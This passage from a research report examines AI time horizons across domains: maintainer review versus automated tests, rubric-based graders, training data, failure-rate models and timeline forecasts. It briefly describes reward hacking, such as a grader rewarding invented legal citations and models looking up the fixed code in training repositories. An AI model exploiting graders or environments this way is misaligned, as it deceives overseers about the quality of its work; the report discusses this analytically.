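The gap for Sonnet 4.5 is about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, which is a delay of eight to 11 months at METR's recent growth rates for software. The individual horizons are rough estimates, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and some of these horizons fall outside that range.

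The study is much less informative about growth, and METR calls its evidence for slower improvement weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic ones, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that set a record at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects maintainers' scores rose faster. In the table, the gap grows from twofold to sixfold between the first model and the last, but most of that increase is between the first two models.

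The correction for inconsistent reviewing also affects the trend. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores with the correction, and 15.5 points more slowly without it. If reviewers reject a third of good work, even a perfect model can't score above about 68%, so models' progress looks slower than it is. The same problem could affect any comparison between work that people judge and work that programs score.

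The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code, and expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, which made the reviews less realistic. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

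OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them for one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 issues.

Training on similar tasks can also inflate benchmark scores. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that to avoid this, benchmark developers would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies build for training, which he considers hard.

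### Did models improve more slowly on messier tasks?

METR's original time-horizon study compared growth on cleaner and messier tasks. Two contractors and a researcher checked each of the longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as conditions that change while the agent is working, mistakes that can't be undone, and the lack of an easy way for the agent to check its answer. Each feature added one point to the task's messiness score. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

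Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. That is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long for an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time, assuming a slope of 0.6.

However, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and cleaner tasks that take less than an hour. METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower.

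This suggests that models reach a given level of performance later on messier tasks but improve at a similar rate, at least within the range of messiness METR tested. But all the tasks were scored automatically, so the analysis can't show how fast models improve on work that no program can score. Even the messier tasks were less messy than a research project.

A task that is messy for people may not be messy for AI. METR made a messier version of a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of reports, giving the files meaningless names and no longer telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, which didn't quite match its real name, and then guessed.

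### Does training on verifiable tasks carry over?

If training on tasks that a program can check improved all other work equally, it would matter much less which tasks those are. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does by training copies of one small model on the same number of prompts, varying the kind of prompt and how they scored the answers. For open-ended conversation, they scored answers with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

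| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Half of each | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% |

Training on mathematics improved programming by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation directly. Adding more questions with checkable answers didn't help. Other researchers trained a similar model on 46 times as many, from many fields, and it scored 30.3% on conversation.

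Training on conversation carried over to mathematics more strongly than the reverse. It improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model had no access to correct answers. So a model can make large gains without a program to check its work, at least when people's preferences are a good guide to quality.

The results come from models with three to eight billion parameters that gave a single answer to each question. The starting model was poor at conversation, so part of its improvement may have come simply from learning to respond properly. Another AI model judged the conversations and may have favored the same qualities as the reward model. On a second conversation benchmark, most of the gap remained after correcting for length and formatting (77.0% versus 62.8%). More importantly, none of the tests involved long tasks, so they can't show whether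 practice at fixing code lengthens an agent's time horizon on research planning, where Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models still lag behind experts.

### Can AI graders replace automatic tests?

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on work without a single right answer. A rubric lists criteria with weights, and an AI grader decides whether an answer meets each one. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the reward is

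r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

A criterion can have a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the score. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives five points for finding the right statute, three for answering the strongest counterargument and two for a clear recommendation, and takes off four for citing a case that doesn't exist. A memo that finds the statute and answers the counterargument, but makes no clear recommendation and cites an invented case, scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. If the grader doesn't notice that the case is invented, the memo scores 0.8, and training will make the model more likely to invent convincing cases. With a single criterion, "the answer is correct", the formula gives the ordinary verifiable reward.

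According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), rubrics have shown promise in science, healthcare, instruction following and agent tasks, but most stay the same throughout training. Once every attempt meets all the criteria, the scores no longer differ and the model stops learning from them, even if the work could still be much better.

Some open-ended work can be divided into parts that are easier to check. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses separate requirements to train models to build web applications. For example, a panel must open when someone clicks a button. The model can meet these requirements in many ways. They cover much of what an application must do, but they don't measure whether it was worth building.

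Graders don't always have to be as capable as the models they train. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged steps in difficult mathematics correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking some tasks takes essentially the same knowledge as doing them. A model can check a completed Sudoku that it couldn't have solved, but it has to know a fact to check it. Judging a research direction is probably more like checking a fact, since a grader with poor judgement would reward poor choices.

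*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a rubric-based grader that averaged 89.4 on four tests of agreement with human preferences, compared with 84.3 for the best conventional open reward model. This result doesn't yet show whether training with rubrics on a larger scale will produce jumps in ability like those from verifiable rewards.

### A lasting gap or a constant delay?

The strongest argument for a lasting gap in growth rates comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It estimates that in early 2026 the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be four times as long.

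The essay argues that easy checking helps in two ways. Companies can train models on the tasks, and agents can write their own tests and keep fixing their work until it passes. A bad decision then does little damage, because the next round of tests exposes it. In the author's trials, agents did three to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects. On an AI research task that depended on choosing good ideas, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress.

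Redwood Research suggests that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, which may advance at a third to half the pace of AI overall. If the time horizon doubled every four months on work that can be checked automatically and every eight to 12 months on work that depends on judgement, the ratio between the two horizons would grow eight- to 16-fold in two years.

The factor of 20 is one person's estimate from a handful of projects, and it may partly reflect how the projects can be split into parts. A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum argues that a large team could complete many such projects even if each person worked only briefly and knew little about the whole project. The time horizon for those projects should then be closer to the length of one person's share, as with METR's sets of independent problems.

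The essay also contains some evidence for a constant delay. Its author estimates that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as those on METR's suite, and doesn't think this gap is growing quickly.

People may also miss progress on hard-to-check work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, meets all 14 only 4% of the time. At 95% each, it meets them all 49% of the time. Someone who only checked whether the result was usable would therefore see years of failure and then a sudden jump.

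In 2023, this task would also have looked useless for training, because nearly every attempt was too poor for a check to separate better from worse. Some work that seems unverifiable now may become trainable in the same way once models produce better attempts. But this example is favourable because the experiment had already been published, which let the author list 14 requirements. Nobody can write such a list for a research direction that no one has tried.

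Mertens and colleagues' data on professional work can support either side. They estimate that time horizons grew at least as fast as in software, even though people rated the answers, but that the average failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. That is much slower progress than on METR's tasks.

Growth rates could also differ for a while and then become equal again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that companies sped up progress from 2024 by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If the expansion shortened the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, but only on verifiable tasks and only for two years, those tasks would end up with horizons about ten times longer than otherwise. They would then keep the same proportional lead.

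To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to score the same work with both automatic tests and expert review, for models released over several years. METR's maintainer study did this for five models, but its 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months longer under maintainer review to two months shorter. A longer series would give a clearer answer. If the sixfold gap for Sonnet 4.5 reflects a constant delay, the gap should still be about sixfold two years later. If horizons double every four months by automatic tests and every eight months by expert review, the gap should grow to about 50-fold in that time, a change large enough to detect even if each horizon were wrong by a factor of two.

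The tasks would have to range from minutes to weeks, and reviewers would need to see human work in every round so that changes in their standards weren't mistaken for changes in the models. Partial scores would show progress even when the work wasn't yet usable.

Two experiments could test the causes. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without tests they can run, to measure how much checking helps during a task. They could also train copies of a model on increasing amounts of verifiable work and have experts judge each copy's work on long tasks that no program can score. If the experts' ratings kept rising with the test scores, the gap would be more likely to be a constant delay. If the ratings levelled off, as conversation did for Yin and colleagues, the gap would probably keep growing until developers found a better way to train models on tasks that no program can score.

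## What else separates domains: training data, task structure or tools?

Scarce training data, long chains of dependent steps, and missing tools or background knowledge can each make a domain harder for AI. Researchers have tested all three to some extent. The clearest results come from comparing programming languages with very different amounts of public code, which tests the role of data, and from artificial tasks with a controlled number of steps, which test the role of structure. But no experiment has varied one of these causes and measured time horizons in two fields, so nobody knows how much each contributes to the gap between software and other work.

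### Training data

Programmers leave an unusually complete public record of their work. A code repository holds a program's earlier versions, often with bug reports, tests and notes on why each change was needed. Models can learn from this record how the work is done as well as what the result looks like. Few other occupations publish anything similar. Law firms keep their drafts confidential, nurses pass on much of what they know in conversation, and negotiators may write down only the final terms.

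Programming offers a way to test how much training data matters, because some languages have far less public code than others. *EsoLang-Bench* tested five leading models in five esoteric languages, invented mainly as jokes or puzzles, that have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. Models that scored 85–95% on standard benchmarks scored 0–11% on equivalent problems in these languages and solved none above the easiest level. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

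This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of scarce data, because people find these languages hard too. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, so a program that takes a minute to write in Python may take an expert hours. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) largely avoids this difficulty by using Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages designed for ordinary work. The four models it tested did well in Python and Java, and in several cases they did about as well in less common languages such as Lua and R. In Gleam and MoonBit they solved some trivial tasks, but the best score on the hardest benchmark was 1%. The scarcity of data may therefore matter little until it is extreme.

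Adding training data also improves performance, which is better evidence that data is a cause. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an earlier project, MultiPL-T, that translated code from Python and other common languages into less common ones. Training on the translations significantly improved models' programming in those languages. Most office work has no comparable source of data to translate.

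Capable agents can partly make up for missing training data. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents that could edit files and run their programs in four esoteric languages. The strongest agents adapted by metaprogramming, or writing a program that generates the code they need. The same six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. In the unfamiliar languages, the standard deviation was 36, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026). Agents with similar scores where training data is plentiful can therefore perform very differently when it is scarce.

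Robotics gives another reason to doubt that a lack of domain data is always what limits progress. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, GPT-6 Astra had early successes against specially trained policies without any training on the specific tasks, so general knowledge and reasoning seem to have made up for some of the missing robot data.

### Practice environments and the choice to invest in coding

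Reinforcement learning requires tasks and an environment where a model can attempt them repeatedly from the same starting point. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about these environments. Those for code and mathematics were the most plentiful, though mathematics often needs no environment. For software, a repository's history provides much of what is needed. A developer can take the code from before a bug was fixed, ask a model to fix the bug, and run the project's tests. However, the model may look up the later version that contains the fix, which defeats the purpose of the exercise.

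Training a model on office work usually requires a replica of the software. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. One replica may support hundreds of tasks, and if the $300,000 copy supported 300, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Most tasks cost another $200 to $2,000 to create, and one company estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, so these costs alone wouldn't stop a large company from training models on office work. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained more about quality than cost. Many replicas have too many bugs to be useful, and it is hard to supervise enough experts to write good tasks.

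Scarce data and scarce practice can also reinforce each other. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which a model already succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. Public code gives models this starting ability in software. In a field with little public data, models may fail too often to learn from practice.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to put coding first. In July 2026, 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reported an estimate by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis that programming accounts for over 70% of what leading AI companies earn from selling API access to their models. The analysts expected these companies to spend more than $10 billion on data this year, and said that good software engineering tasks now sell for over $10,000 each. AI companies also use their own products. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly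 every month* measures this use at OpenAI by what it would cost at API prices.

If investment explains much of software's lead, other kinds of work should catch up as spending on them grows. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. SemiAnalysis describes replicas of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail that developers can combine into larger exercises, in which a message might change the request halfway through. Computer use improved quickly over roughly the same period. But AI companies don't publish how much they train their models in each field, and models improved in other ways too, so the effect of this spending on time horizons is plausible but untested.

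### A constant chance of failure

Task structure could explain why success falls steeply with length in one domain and barely at all in another. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's software results. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

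p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

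The model has one number to fit for each agent, while METR's logistic curve has two, and Ord judged that both fitted about equally well overall. The one-number model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 0.20h. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, give a ratio of 0.25. This ratio can't show which curve is right, because METR read both horizons off a logistic fit.

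In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a more general formula, the Weibull distribution, which we can write as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. At that value, the failure rate drops by about 24% each time the length of work completed doubles. Newer AI models had lower failure rates throughout, but k changed little.

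For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the three formulas give:

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Logistic curve (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

The last two columns are close near the 50% horizon and far apart at high reliability. The gap is even larger in the fits to METR's data, where the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull formula as under the logistic one. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord concludes that the data aren't enough to choose between them. Outside METR's suite, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant failure rate with a logistic curve on mathematical programming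 puzzles. Both gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

People have a k of about 0.37. A person with the same two-hour horizon would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 9% for the agent. The person would do worse than the agent on very short tasks. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human data combine people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

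A mixture of tasks can do the same for AI. An agent with a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest would complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, an agent that completed 58% of one-hour tasks would complete only 12% of four-hour tasks. The mixed agent's overall failure rate falls, even though its rate on any given task stays the same, because most of the long tasks it completes are ones that suit it.

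METR's data contain signs of such a mixture. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted a task several times, all attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length, the figure would be about 60%. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the agent can't do, and fewer from random slips that accumulate over time. So a falling failure rate in these data isn't good evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

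### Dependent steps, repairable mistakes and divisible work

If every step of a task must succeed, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to explain why progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

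That paper also tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Accuracy on each step still fell as the number of steps grew. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the record of their work contained earlier mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect. These results are direct evidence that length itself can cause failures, though the tasks were simpler than most real work.

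Being able to repair mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. If the agent with 99% accuracy noticed and fixed four-fifths of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps would do lasting damage, and it would have an even chance of completing 346 steps instead of 69. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and tests often show where a mistake is. A surgeon or a negotiator often can't undo a mistake. Two domains with the same number of steps and error rate could therefore have very different horizons.

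Errors can also do less damage when work divides into separate parts. Suppose a project has ten such parts, and an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. It has an 11% chance of getting all ten right at the first attempt. If someone identifies the failed parts and the agent retries each one once, the chance rises to 66%, assuming the attempts are independent. When each part depends on the one before, an early error may force the agent to redo everything after it.

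Mertens and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of their results on professional work. If the number of dependent steps grows in proportion to T^γ, where T is the task's length, the slope of the success curve is −γ/σ. Here σ measures how much luck and other unmeasured factors affect success. A flat curve could mean that γ is small, so longer tasks have few extra dependent steps, or that σ is large, and the slope alone isn't enough to tell which.

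The slopes for different occupations don't clearly support the explanation based on steps. The steepest was for personal care and service, at −0.39 per tenfold increase in task length, compared with −0.29 for computing and mathematics. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true order could differ. Mertens and colleagues didn't count the steps in their tasks and say that their findings don't depend on this explanation. Researchers could test it with tasks that take people equally long but contain different numbers of dependent steps.

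### When length doesn't measure difficulty

METR left Video-MME, a video question-answering benchmark, out of its main comparison. On this benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths were one minute and 42 minutes, the slope would be about 0.14, less than a quarter of the usual figure for software. Extending the trend, METR calculated that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which is far longer than any in the benchmark.

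To check whether most of a long video is irrelevant to the question, METR used CG-Bench, which records how much of each video someone needs to see to answer. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions and found that the success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require many more steps than questions about short ones.

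Price can be just as poor a guide to how hard a task is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, o1 did not do significantly worse on more expensive jobs. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks. METR recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or the money earned, rather than calculating a "task value horizon".

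These results show that researchers should check that a substitute for human working time predicts success before they use it. People can skip through a video to find an answer, and a client may pay more for reasons other than the amount of work. Neither benchmark used human working time, which METR couldn't find for the video questions, so the results don't show that it is a bad measure.

### Why equal doublings may not be equal progress

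Even measured human time doesn't always track difficulty for AI. In METR's suite, difficulty stays roughly flat across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found this in their October 2026 study by giving each of the 228 tasks a difficulty score based on which of 26 AI models had solved it, then fitting a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

To check whether the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted the curve to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest. The flexible curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same results.

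Human time is still a good guide to task difficulty over the whole range. *BRIDGE* found that a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores for the leading models were almost identical to METR's horizons when put on the same scale. METR's chart therefore records growing ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion of ability into minutes is misleading.

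The flat stretch matters because a small gain in ability can carry a model through it and multiply its horizon several times. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could become unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

The problem is larger between domains because each may have its own curve. For example, better training might raise the log-odds of success by 1.2 on every task in two domains. If the first domain's slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, its horizon doubles twice, becoming four times as long. If the second domain's slope is 0.2, its horizon doubles six times, becoming 64 times as long. Someone comparing only the horizons would conclude that AI had improved three times as fast in the second domain, although the odds of success rose by the same factor in both.

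It is also unclear whether the flat stretch would appear in another set of software tasks. It may reflect something about work of that length, or just the tasks METR happened to include. METR could help settle this by timing and testing new tasks between two and 30 minutes long in the usual way.

### Tools, physical action and inside knowledge

An agent can know how to do a task but lack the tools or control to do it. Computer-use agents got better at short tasks as their clicking improved, which fits the idea that perception and control had held them back, but the models also improved in other ways over the same period. Changing the tools but not the model is a better test. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the best models scored only slightly higher with code tools than with a browser, so by then the browser was no longer a large obstacle on those tasks.

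Physical work adds constraints that better reasoning can't fully remove. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists limited reaction time, the robot's mechanical limits, unpredictable changes in its surroundings, and actions that can't be undone. Nobody has measured how much each constraint shortens time horizons.

The time a person takes may also be a poor measure of how hard a physical task is for a robot. People pick up soft or slippery objects without thinking, but this may be harder for a robot than a long series of simple movements. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that another measure might better predict robots' success. It could be the precision required or the number of times the robot must grasp something.

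Inside knowledge is easier to test because researchers can include it or leave it out. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's shortened prompts, and METR's contractors needed extra time. Both findings support inside knowledge as a cause, but they don't show how much it contributes to the differences between domains.

Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in their prompts, but they warn that providing it in a real workplace may be difficult, expensive or prohibited by regulations. Software probably has an advantage here too, since much of what an agent needs to know is already in the repository. In other work, a company could give an agent access to its files and messages, but some knowledge isn't in them. If nobody wrote down why a team abandoned an approach two years ago, the agent has to ask someone, and few benchmarks include anyone it can ask.

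## What goes wrong when forecasts rest on the software trend alone?

Forecasters who apply the software trend to other work can be wrong by years, because they have to assume that the other work has the same time horizon, the same growth rate, or both. Dismissing the trend is also risky, because software horizons grew faster in 2026 than experienced forecasters expected, and AI that speeds up software research could speed up progress in other domains.

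### How forecasters turn a horizon into a date

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, introduced its current forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the original version, forecasters chose the time horizon they thought such a system would need. They then used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that horizon would require and when companies would have it.

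The forecast date is sensitive to these choices. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one year. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

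As a simplified example, suppose the 80% horizon is three hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes 11 doublings, or five years at 5.5 months each. Reaching a horizon of one working year takes 9.4 doublings, or just over three years at four months each.

Forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling will take as long as the last. If the first takes T months and each one after that takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

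T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. With a steady four months per doubling, 9.4 doublings take 38 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 25 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% longer, they take 58. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

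Past data don't show whether the time horizon is growing at a steady exponential rate or faster. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated when the horizon would reach 125 years of human work. The 95% interval is mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and mid-2028 to early 2032 if it follows one form of faster growth that fits the data equally well.

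By August the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift instead of time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was two at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from one to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

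That result depends heavily on the starting value, for which the update gives several estimates:

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Staff surveys give figures that are too high if employees overrate their tools. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and said earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Uplift is closer than the time horizon to what the forecasters want to know, but nobody has measured it well.

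### Where a result about software becomes a claim about all work

These dates concern programming at AI companies. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI next automates research taste (the ability to choose good research directions), and AI development then speeds up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its most important new evidence was METR's assessment that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

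A forecaster can extend a software result to AI research by assuming that AI's judgement will improve along with its coding, and then to all work by assuming that automated researchers could soon build AI that does everything else. This is more careful than assuming that AI has the same horizon in accounting as in software, but a software horizon is not evidence for either assumption.

Direct evidence on the first step is mixed. In August, Lifland and his co-authors cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on verifiable tasks. But Newsroom America reported that when METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations by hand, they found none useful. A forecaster who measures research taste only on verifiable tasks may therefore repeat the problem with the software horizon at this step.

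### What a lag means in years

A horizon 50 times shorter than software's is log₂ 50, or 5.6, doublings behind. If it doubles every four months, it reaches software's present level in about 23 months. At 20 months per doubling, the rate METR estimated for Tesla's driving software, it takes more than nine years. The same gap today can therefore mean very different delays:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow 50-fold |
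|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | About 2,800-fold | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | About 100-fold | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 23 months |
| 4.9 months | 5.5-fold | 30-fold | 28 months |
| 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 18.5-fold | 32 months |
| 20 months | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 9.4 years |

METR's older software suite gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months for models released since 2024, while the Lyptus study of offensive cybersecurity gave 5.7 months. If two domains started with the same time horizon and grew at these rates, their horizons would differ more than fivefold after two years.

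Uncertainty about software alone can be just as large. If the doubling time is between 2.1 and 4.9 months, growth over a year could be anywhere from 5-fold to 52-fold. The forecast also depends on which period is used to estimate the trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Over two years, the older rate gives about ninefold growth and the newer one about 100-fold.

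An organisation that judges AI by its software horizon alone may trust it with work it can't yet do. A benefits office might see a 16-hour software horizon and hand over two-day cases, but a system that programs well may still struggle with the office's database or miss something a claimant didn't write down. The error can be large even within computing. Naam found that benchmark-based predictions of the 80% horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

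### Does full automation have to wait for the slowest skill?

AI can take over a whole job only when it has every skill the job needs. Suppose a research job involves month-long tasks (about 160 hours) that require programming, computer use and judgement. If the programming horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours in 13 months. A computer-use horizon that starts at one hour and grows at the same rate takes 29 months. If the judgement horizon also starts at one hour but doubles only every eight months, full automation takes almost five years, however fast programming improves.

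Kwa built a similar limit into a simpler forecasting model, which he described in a February note for METR (2026). It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa left out time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined to show whether their growth will speed up. He instead estimated f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the speed-up is

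1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which also describes how much a computer program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. AI that does half the tasks can at most double the speed of the work, and AI that does 90% can make it at most ten times as fast. If AI can't do the last 10%, making it faster at everything else doesn't raise that limit.

In Kwa's model, f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and assumed that raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, with a factor of 2.6 from more hardware and 5 from better algorithms. With the middle values of these ranges and constant growth, f reaches 99% in just under six years. Kwa's full simulation, which also includes slower hardware growth and the effect of automation on research, gave a median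 date in 2032.

Kwa chose cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates all of AI research, and a surplus of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Even so, most simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. If he is right, AI could transform a field while people still do some of its tasks.

Companies can also work around an AI's weak skills. If AI chooses experiments badly but runs them cheaply, a company can run 20 instead of trying to pick the best two. The AI Futures Project allows for a little of this substitution. Under a standard economic formula with the project's default setting, automating 90% of tasks makes the work about 32 times as fast, compared with ten times under Kwa's assumption.

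Running more experiments takes more computing power, which could become the next limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed without hitting this limit. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, though a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

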